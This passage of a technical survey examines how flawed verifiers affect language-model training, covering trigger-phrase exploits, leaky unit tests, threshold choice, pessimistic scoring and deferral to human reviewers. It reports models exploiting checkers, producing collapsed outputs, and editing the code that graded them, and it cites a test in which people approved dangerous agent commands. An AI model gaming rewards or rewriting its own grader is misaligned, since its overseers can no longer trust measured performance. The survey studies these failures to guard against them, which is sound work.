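To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They compute each output's advantage using the exact checker, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average true advantage of outputs containing trigger t

A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same question. The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time approving every answer that contained a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern:

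| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase while adding |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase while adding |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without it |

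Triggers are most dangerous when they are frequent and correlated with bad answers. Rare triggers correlated with bad answers tend to disappear, because correct answers also earn rewards and move the model away from them. Triggers correlated with good answers spread even when they are rare, but they cause a plateau rather than a collapse.

These results suggest that error rates measured before training are an unreliable guide to how training will turn out. In the "reason step by" run, the checker approved every right answer and at first only about 13% to 15% of wrong ones. Its J was therefore about 0.86, as good as the lenient point's, but the model still ended at 2%. In another test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that passed by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial FAR but made the outcome worse, probably because it taught the models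 to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

When the checker approved "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer ended in collapse. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the keyword at all. A patch that catches only half of an exploit's uses may therefore be worth having, even though it would look inadequate as a security measure.

Occasional use of an exact checker also helped. When it was used on one training step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then approved every answer, so the only useful training signal came from the exact checker.

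The outcomes held when the researchers repeated the main runs with three random seeds, tried two other training algorithms and used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they changed with the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so the flaw involving that word did no harm. Accepting near misses, which caused only a plateau in the other models, made this one collapse in most settings. The task is also simple, and the researchers wrote each flaw by hand, so the experiment is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

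### Errors in real verifiers

Language-model judges have failed in training much as the artificial checkers did. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the same stock opening phrase because the judge approved it. In tests with another judge on math problems, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers within about 170 steps. Retraining that judge on known exploits prevented the collapses, but a new search still found inputs that it wrongly approved 9% to 31% of the time.

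A larger judge can be much safer to train against. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's pass rate on the real tests peaked at 87%, compared with 90% after training on the tests themselves. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70%, then fell while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller judge's approvals were less reliable. Because each judge was used in only one run and judged different outputs, the comparison can't separate the judge's weaknesses from the habits of the model it trained.

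Model-based verifiers differ in type as well as size. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model learned to fool a verifier that writes out a judgment, and the reward diverged from true accuracy at about step 450. A verifier that only outputs a classification remained robust.

#### Leaky tests that did little harm

Unit tests also approve wrong programs, and they approve the same ones every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training in a preregistered experiment. In both versions of the experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 short programming tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task.

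The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points worse on separate tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. False approvals were as common early in training as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Two other small models gave similar results. This looks more like the model repeating old errors than learning to exploit the tests.

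The result is reassuring but limited. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they may be too weak to find exploits, and they were trained only briefly. The extra tests were also an imperfect standard, because the tasks were the MBPP tasks mentioned earlier, and only about half of the apparent false approvals on those were real bugs.

Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce false approvals. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ranked the tasks by how many programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the false approvals rewarded in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks removes about half of those false approvals. This takes much less work than making every test stricter.

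Wrong answer keys are another fixed error that a model can't easily exploit. When researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones, average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. Only rechecking the answers helped. Correcting for random noise didn't, even with the true error rate, because the errors followed patterns in the model's mistakes.

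#### False rejections that lowered the endpoint

Rule-based math checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in unexpected formats. In the TinyV study, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, these rejections slowed early learning and lowered the final result. Xu and colleagues added a small language model that reviewed only the answers the rules had rejected. Average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5%, and each training step took 6% longer.

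A gain of 2.7 points is modest but larger than the loss from leaky tests in Zhang's experiment. TinyV can only add approvals, so it may also add false ones, and the study doesn't report how often it does.

### Lenient or strict?

Developers setting a threshold for training get conflicting advice. Rad and colleagues recommend measuring J, which is higher at the lenient point (0.85) than at the strict point (0.40). The sampling ceiling depends on TAR divided by FAR, which is higher at the strict point (80) than at the lenient point (18). Gupta and Joshi list the choice between J and precision among the field's open disagreements.

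Distinguishing between types of error resolves much of the conflict. The next table applies the two formulas for the best possible model to the running example, at a base rate of 10%. "Fixed" means the verifier makes the same mistakes on the same outputs, and "random" means it makes new ones each time.

| KL penalty (β) | Fixed errors, lenient | Fixed errors, strict | Random errors, lenient | Random errors, strict |
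|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 28% | 38% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 79% | 89% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 90% | 99.8% | 85% |
| Close to 0 | 67% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

With random errors, the lenient point does at least as well as the strict point in every row, and training reaches that result sooner. With fixed errors, the strict point does better unless the penalty is strong, because the bad outputs that pass at the lenient point keep passing no matter how long training lasts.

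Plesner and colleagues originally advised developers to put precision first, but they say in their revised paper that their experiments can't support a general preference. They had tried to compare wrong rejections and wrong approvals by giving them different rates. In each group of answers, one random draw decided whether all the good answers would fail, and another decided whether all the bad ones would pass. If only one of these happens, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If both happen, the bad answers get the higher reward. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chances of these outcomes, so the test could not have found a difference between the errors. The case for precision now rests mainly on the sampling ceiling and the damage that exploits do.

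Few real verifiers make purely random errors. Unit tests and reward models with a threshold usually give identical outputs the same verdict. But fixed errors can act like random ones if the model can't find a pattern in them. Egashira and colleagues' checker sometimes approved any answer whose length fell in a certain range. The models found this hard to exploit, so the FAR mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. For errors like these, J is the better guide, and a developer can use a lenient threshold.

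The TAR/FAR ratio is the better guide when the same recognizable mistakes keep getting approved, training is long and the KL penalty is weak. Even a strict threshold must approve some good answers to each prompt, because otherwise training can reinforce only false approvals.

Neither figure is enough once a model can find an exploit, because both describe outputs from before it found one. The exploit's effect then depends mainly on whether it scores above the threshold. Suppose half of a model's honest answers are good. Its honest answers then earn an average reward of 0.475 at the lenient threshold and 0.20 at the strict one. An exploit that passes both thresholds earns 1 at either, so moving to the strict threshold increases its advantage over the average honest answer from about 0.53 to 0.80. If the exploit's score lies between the two thresholds, the same move reduces its reward to 0.

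Making legitimate rewards rare has caused problems in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe models that could edit the code that graded them. The models gave up after their early attempts at cheating failed, but then they tried again and succeeded, most readily where legitimate rewards were rare. A developer who finds an exploit should therefore check its scores before changing the threshold. If the exploit scores as high as the best good answers, a stricter threshold would only make it more attractive.

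### How far the evidence reaches

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

Qwen models can respond unusually to bad rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so training on them should not help, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

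Models differ just as much in how well they tolerate ordinary errors. With the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4, a value at which Rad and colleagues' theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. However, after researchers trained six models on examples that included a few cases of cheating, two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. An error rate that is safe for one model is therefore weak evidence of what is safe for another, even on the same task with the same verifier.

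## Deliberately pessimistic scores: methods and evidence

A system that picks the best of many candidates, or trains a model against a checker, tends to find outputs that the checker overrates. Developers often respond by trusting high scores less, which they call pessimism. The word covers three different adjustments:

| Adjustment | Reason for it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold | A false approval does more harm than a false rejection | The probability an output needs for approval |
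| Selection correction | The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high | The estimate of quality, to make it accurate |
| Margin | The estimate may be wrong in ways nobody has measured | The estimate of quality, to put it below the best guess |

Only the margin is pessimism in the strict sense, because it scores an output below the best estimate of its quality.

Teams can easily count the same risk twice. Suppose a false approval is 10 times as bad as a false rejection and the base rate is 50%. One team sets the threshold for that cost ratio. Another team, worried about the same risk, divides the odds behind every score by 10 before passing it on. Together, these choices have the same effect as setting the threshold for a ratio of 100. For the checker with a d′ of 2, the TAR falls from 44% to 10% and the total cost per 1,000 outputs rises from 359 to 454. If a third team divides the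 odds by 10 again, fewer than 1% of good outputs pass and the cost is about 496, almost the same as approving nothing (500).

### The optimizer's curse

The name for the overestimate that selection produces comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error that averages zero, and a system picks the option with the highest score. On average:

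winning score ≥ score of the truly best option = true value of the best option ≥ true value of the chosen option

The first step holds because the winning score is at least as high as every other score, and the equality holds because the errors average zero. So the winning score is too high on average whenever noise can affect the choice, even though no single score is biased. The errors don't need to be normally distributed or independent.

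The size of the overestimate does depend on the noise. If all options have the same true value and the errors are independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score is too high by:

| Number of options | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Noise that produces extreme errors more often than a bell curve does would make these figures grow faster.

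Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate. With three options whose true values are one unit apart, the overestimate is 0.54 and the system picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of two units, the overestimate is 0.21 and the system picks the best option 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper gave an overestimate of 0.22 for a gap of one unit.

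### Correcting the overestimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, a distribution that describes how true values vary before anyone sees a score. If true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise follows one with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best estimate is:

estimate = m + k × (score − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every score toward the mean. Suppose m is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, so k is 0.5. The best of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.55 and an average true quality of 1.77. Halving the score gives the true quality on average, even though the formula doesn't include the number of candidates.

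A developer who halves the score and then subtracts the average overestimate, 1.77, corrects for the same error twice and would wrongly conclude that the best of 100 answers is no better than a typical one. Developers can make the same mistake with calibrated probabilities, which already include the shrinkage.

The formula assumes that the developer knows the size of the noise. If its standard deviation were really 2 and the developer still used a k of 0.5, the best of 100 would have an average estimate of 2.80 and an average true quality of 1.12. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a 2025 paper on A/B tests, addresses a related problem, a badly chosen prior. Its method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor as well as a common one.

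The formula also assumes equal noise for every option. Under that assumption, shrinkage preserves the ranking, so it can improve a decision to approve or reject the winner but can't stop best-of-N from picking an exploit. Shrinkage can change which option wins if some scores are noisier than others. A comment under Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gives the example of ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The others hold 45 each, but their labels have random errors of up to about 20, and one reads 60. Picking the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than picking the accurately labeled one. Shrinking only the noisy labels toward the average can put the accurately labeled box first.

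Exploits also break the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. The formula removes the same share of any excess, so a higher score always gives a higher estimate. But in the earlier example of a threshold that backfires, the correct estimate would have fallen as scores approached the range where exploits cluster.

### Lower confidence bounds

Much of the theory of margins comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, online algorithms add a bonus to uncertain actions to encourage exploration, while pessimistic offline algorithms subtract a penalty instead. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyze one such algorithm, pessimistic value iteration. It starts from the last step of a task and works backward:

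1. For each action in each situation, estimate the immediate reward plus the value of what follows.
2. Subtract a penalty at least as large as the likely error in that estimate. The result is a lower confidence bound.
3. Choose the action with the highest bound.
4. Use that bound as the value of the situation, and move back one step.

For a single decision, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty addresses the optimizer's curse when some actions' scores are noisier than others. Suppose each trial of an action has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Action A averaged 0.5 over 100 trials, and action B scored 1.2 in its only trial. Subtracting two standard errors gives lower bounds of 0.3 for A and −0.8 for B, so the algorithm picks A even though B scored higher.

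The guarantee follows in three steps, as long as no estimate is off by more than its penalty:

true value of chosen action ≥ its bound ≥ bound of best action ≥ true value of best action − 2 × penalty of best action

The possible loss therefore depends only on how well the data cover the best action. In the example, it is at most 0.4 if A is really the best action but could be as much as 4 if B is. Jin and colleagues prove that, for a class of problems with linear structure, no algorithm has a much better worst case.

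Choosing actions by a lower bound can give a good worst case without giving a good average. If the prior is right, choosing by the shrunk estimate gives the best average result, while choosing by a lower bound means passing over poorly covered actions even when they are probably better.

The penalty must also cover the errors in all the estimates at once. For 1,000 actions and 95% confidence, that takes about 4.1 standard errors, compared with about 2 for a single action. A penalty based on the full range of possible outcomes can be needlessly large. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) shows that it is much more pessimistic than one based on the outcomes' measured variance. For example, if a yes-or-no outcome is good 99% of the time, its standard deviation is about a tenth of its range.

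Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score would not change which one best-of-N selects. A margin affects that choice only if some outputs get a larger penalty than others, so its usefulness depends on how well the developer can identify outputs with unreliable scores.

### Reward-model ensembles

An early approach was to train an ensemble of reward models on the same preferences from different random starting points. Each answer's score was the ensemble's average minus a multiple of the members' disagreement, or the lowest score any member gave. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, cite a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce reward hacking (high reward without real quality) but don't eliminate it. Eisenstein and colleagues attributed this to errors that the members share. For example, if the people who gave the preferences favored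 long answers, every member may overrate length.

Disagreement among ensemble members can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose five members each have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their scores differ by a standard deviation of about 0.45, which suggests that their average is typically off by only 0.2. It is actually off by about 0.92, and even an unlimited number of members would reduce that only to 0.89. Each additional member takes as much compute to train as the original reward model.

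### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a single reward model and limit how strongly the system can favor answers that the generator rarely writes. Their method, inference-time pessimism, maximizes:

average score − β × (C − 1)/2

Here C is the same average ratio of delivery to generation probabilities that Mukherjee and colleagues limit. The strength of the penalty is β, as with the KL penalty in training. The algorithm has three steps:

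1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (score − c)/β, or zero if that is negative, choosing the cutoff c so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a set of draws in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and deliver the first one accepted. If none is accepted, deliver one further draw.

Suppose 90% of a generator's answers are bad and score 0.2, 9% are good and score 0.6, and 1% are exploits that score 1.0. With N large enough for the algorithm to work as intended, the delivered answers are:

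| Method | Ordinary bad | Good | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism, β = 1 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.1 | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.044 | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Best-of-25 | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| First answer to score at least 0.6 | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The table includes the best β for this example (0.044) and the best N for best-of-N (25). Generating more answers at a fixed β doesn't increase the share of exploits, whereas best-of-N eventually selects only exploits as N grows. But pessimism offers little protection if β is too small, and a plain threshold of 0.6 does better than either method in this example.

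The guarantee limits the method's loss relative to any better way of answering the prompt. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the generator's ordinary answers, and let C now describe the better method's answers. If β is about ε/√C and N is large enough, the loss is at most a constant times √(C × ε²). Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this guarantee except by reducing the constant. Best-of-N can guarantee no better than about the cube root of C × ε², even with the best N. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the two bounds are about 0.03 and 0.10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

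Developers rarely know C or ε, so they have to tune β. The guarantee is also only a lower bound on accuracy, so accuracy that starts above the bound can still fall as N grows.

Huang and colleagues used four reward models to test the method on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Each cell in the table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the unaided model, first for pessimism and then for best-of-8,192. MMLU here means the math and chemistry parts of a multiple-choice exam.

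| Test | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain came on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N was worse than not selecting. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N. They suspect the gains are small because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal in that case.

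### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

A developer can also build the margin into the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET, which lowers the scores of answers that selection would exploit:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on human preferences.
2. For a batch of prompts, generate a set of answers (usually 64 per prompt) and pick the one that the current reward model scores highest.
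3. Adjust the reward model to score these winners lower relative to reference answers, while still predicting the human preferences well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the language model on the resulting reward.

Having to fit the preferences keeps the reward model from marking down everything. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N with the new reward model does about as well as best-of-N with any other reward model whose choices the preference data cover. The proof assumes that the new reward model could represent the true reward.

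One test of PET used a summarization task with 1-billion-parameter models, and another language model judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones. Compared with the ordinary reward model, PET raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% with best-of-16, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with best-of-128. The ordinary model's win rate was still rising with more candidates, so this part of the experiment doesn't show PET preventing a collapse.

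Reinforcement learning gave a clearer result:

| Win rate after training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Training with neither a KL penalty nor a pessimistic reward ruined the model. Either one alone brought the win rate to about 40%, but using both lowered it to 36.0%. Both guard against overrated answers, so this is the most direct evidence that counting one risk twice does harm. It comes from one small model and one task, and a weaker KL penalty might have done less damage.

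### The caution penalty

Yu and colleagues use unusualness as a sign that a score is unreliable. They call their penalty caution, because it reverses a technique that rewards learning algorithms for curiosity:

1. Collect ordinary answers from the generator. They need no labels.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer.
3. Measure the network's squared prediction error on each new candidate. The error tends to be larger for answers unlike those in training.
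4. Put the errors and reward scores on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the error from the reward, and pick the candidate with the highest result.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per problem, and OASST scored them. The researchers trained the penalty only on GSM8K answers but also tested it on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

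| Accuracy | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best N | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K, 512 answers | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500, best N | 11.5% | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| MATH-500, 512 answers | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, best N | 17.3% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 512 answers | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the reward with the penalty for unusual answers prevented most of the loss from generating too many candidates. But the penalty alone, which selects the most ordinary answer, did almost as well there and better on the other two tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, it was twice as accurate as the combination. These results show that OASST's high scores were a poor guide to quality. They are much weaker evidence that a margin would improve a good reward model.

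Part of the gain may also come from formatting. The prompts required the final answer in a set format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out answers that break it. A simple format check might have achieved some of the same improvement.

A separate experiment on GSM8K varied the penalty weight. At a weight of 1.0, the system did not use the reward score. A comparison version predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation.

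| Weight on the penalty | Accuracy with caution, 512 answers | Accuracy with a random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The strongest setting did slightly worse than a weight of 0.6 or 0.8, so even this weak reward model contributed something. Finding the best weight requires labeled answers, and a developer with a better reward model would probably want a lower weight.

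### When a margin does harm

Uncertainty by itself doesn't justify a margin. Suppose a developer thinks an output's chance of being good is equally likely to be 88% or 98%. If a wrong approval is 10 times as costly as a wrong rejection, approval requires a chance of about 91%. The average is 93%, so the expected cost, measured in wrong rejections, is 0.70 for approving and 0.93 for rejecting. A developer who used 88% to be safe would reject the output and raise the expected cost by a third.

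A margin needs further justification. The best estimate may be too high because an optimizer will find exploits that the calibration data missed, or several false approvals may do more harm together than the sum of their individual harms. Even with such a justification, a margin can fail in three situations.

**Exploits can have low estimated uncertainty.** Suppose an exploit scores 5 with an estimated uncertainty of 0.1, and a good answer scores 3 with an uncertainty of 1. Subtracting the uncertainty increases the exploit's lead from 2 to 2.9. An ensemble underestimates an exploit's uncertainty when its members share an error, and caution does so when the exploit resembles ordinary answers. In Zhang's experiment with leaky unit tests, the untrained model already wrote the kinds of wrong programs that passed, so a penalty on unusual outputs would have detected little.

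Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model where the reward's errors come only from features unrelated to true quality and the penalty detects exactly those features. They don't present this as a realistic model of language. Their experiments also show how detection can fail. Larger prediction networks fitted the reward model's representations better but gave lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for simpler networks). Yu and colleagues think this happened because the larger networks also predicted the representations of unusual answers well. Retraining the network on a model's latest outputs could cause a similar problem, since an exploit that has become common would no longer look unusual.

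**Scores can be too low even before a pessimistic adjustment.** With the most underconfident version of Laya, adding a tenfold margin to an intended cost ratio of 10 would produce an effective ratio of 100,000. Checkers that reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats also score those answers too low. Calibration would show whether scores are too high or too low, which a developer needs to know before lowering them.

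A penalty on unusualness makes sense only if unusual outputs are less often good than ordinary ones with the same score. Suppose that 95% of outputs at some score are good and 10% are unusual. If a wrong approval is 10 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the developer should approve only outputs that are at least 91% likely to be good. The developer should then reject the unusual outputs if only 70% of them are good, but approve them if 96% are. About 100 labeled unusual outputs would be enough to tell 70% from 96%. With those labels, the developer can include unusualness in the calibrated probability, and a further penalty would count the same evidence twice.

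The risk is greatest on hard prompts. If a generator is right 5% of the time and makes the same mistake 60% of the time, its most typical answer is wrong, and strongly favoring typical answers would select that mistake.

### Agents that assume the worst

The most ambitious case for a margin concerns an agent that acts in the world, where some mistakes are irreversible and nobody can list them all in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that considers many possible models of its environment and updates their probabilities as it learns. An agent that is 95% pessimistic acts as follows:

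1. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than 95% of its beliefs.
2. It finds the plan whose expected reward is highest under the worst of those models.
3. It compares that worst-case value with an estimate of what a trusted mentor would achieve. If the mentor seems sufficiently better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

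Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, the agent's collection includes a model that matches reality until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after, so no observation can rule the model out before the event. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep this model under consideration, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even be able to recognize it, but a computer must be able to detect it within certain limits of time and memory.

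The required pessimism can be extreme. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − pessimism level) divided by the initial probability of the zero-reward model. If that probability is one in a million, keeping the chance below 1% requires a pessimism level of 99.999999%. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can lower the required level.

The agent is also as reluctant to cause a beneficial new event as a disastrous one, because the proof applies equally to both. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more often. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long that takes and have no practical algorithm for complex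 environments. They also cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which always assuming the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

Both results depend on the mentor. Pessimism discourages the agent from exploring, so it learns about better options partly by watching the mentor. The safety result covers only the agent's own actions, so it doesn't rule out a disaster caused by the mentor.

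## Two-stage checks and the option to defer

Cohen and Hutter's agent can leave a decision to its mentor. Similarly, a system can send a doubtful output to a person or a more accurate checker instead of approving or rejecting it. This often costs less than using the best single threshold.

### When to defer

Suppose a review costs c and the reviewer is always right. Comparing c with the expected costs of approving, (1 − p) × C_FA, and rejecting, p × C_FR, gives the cheapest choice:

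- reject if p is below c / C_FR
- approve if p is above 1 − c / C_FA
- defer if p is in between

If a false approval costs 10, a false rejection 1 and a review 0.2, the system should reject outputs whose probability of being acceptable is below 0.20, approve those above 0.98 and defer the rest to review. Without deferral, the single threshold would be 0.91, so most of the deferred range covers outputs that the system would otherwise reject.

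Deferral is worth using only if a review costs less than deciding at the single threshold, where the choice is hardest. Approving and rejecting have the same expected cost there, C_FA × C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR), which is 0.91 in this example.

C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for pattern recognition. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes in which both errors cost 1, so the cutoffs are c and 1 − c. It also points out that the rule only requires knowing on which side of each cutoff p falls. A checker's probabilities therefore need to be accurate near 0.20 and 0.98, but not elsewhere. (Papers on this subject often call deferral "rejection", so their "reject rate" is the share of items deferred.)

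The lenient and strict points of the running example can serve as the two cutoffs. The table gives the total cost per 1,000 outputs, using the same costs as above.

| Policy | 50% base rate | 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient point alone | 300 | 460 |
| Strict point alone | 325 | 105 |
| Approve nothing | 500 | 100 |
| Approve above the strict threshold, review down to the lenient one | 130 | 73 |
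| Review everything above the lenient threshold | 145 | 37 |

At a 50% base rate, 98.8% of the outputs above the strict threshold are good, so the system should approve them. Between the two thresholds, 92% are good, so the system should send those outputs for review. At a 10% base rate, only 90% of the outputs above the strict threshold are good, which is below the 98% needed to justify approval, so they should go to review too.

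*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) finds the two cutoffs from the ROC curve, which helps when scores aren't probabilities. Each cutoff is where the curve's slope equals a ratio calculated from the base rate and the costs, including the cost of deferral. If the cutoffs come out in the wrong order, deferral costs too much to be worthwhile. Tortorella tried seven sets of costs on a small diabetes dataset, and deferral was worthwhile only in the three with the highest error costs. In the most extreme of these, the rule deferred 70% of the people with diabetes and 57% of those without.

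### When reviewers are few or tired

Few teams could review more than half of all outputs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimizes cost while keeping the share of deferred items below a limit. A developer can get the same effect by raising c in the formula until the number of reviews is manageable.

Reviews save the most when p is close to the single threshold of 0.91. In the running example at a 10% base rate, 135 of every 1,000 outputs score above the lenient threshold. If reviewers have time for only 45, they should take the ones above the strict threshold, because when most outputs are bad, the decision is close for the highest-scoring ones. The system should reject the rest. The total cost is then 69, compared with 37 for reviewing all 135 and 100 for approving nothing.

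Real reviewers also make mistakes, especially when they see many harmless items in a row. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

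The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automatic check. But the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests people pay more attention when asked fewer, larger questions.

If a reviewer misses a share m of bad outputs, the expected cost of deferring rises to c + (1 − p) × m × C_FA. In the example with costs of 10, 1 and 0.2, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad outputs is never worth using. Even at a p of 0.91, deferring would cost 0.99, while approving or rejecting would cost 0.91. The reviewer would have to catch at least 22% to be worth using at all. With a reviewer who catches 89%, deferral does pay, but the lower cutoff rises from 0.20 to 0.62, because sending a reviewer many bad outputs lets some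 of them through. (These figures assume that the reviewer never rejects a good output.)

Doctors face the same problem because medical tests are imperfect and can do harm. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* gives two thresholds for the chance of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

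### A cheap check followed by an accurate one

The reviewer can also be a second classifier. Medical screening programs often start with a sensitive test that misses few sick people, then give a more specific test only to those who test positive. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that the second test can be slower and more expensive because few people need it. For HIV, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2015) recommends using the most sensitive test first and the most specific ones after it.

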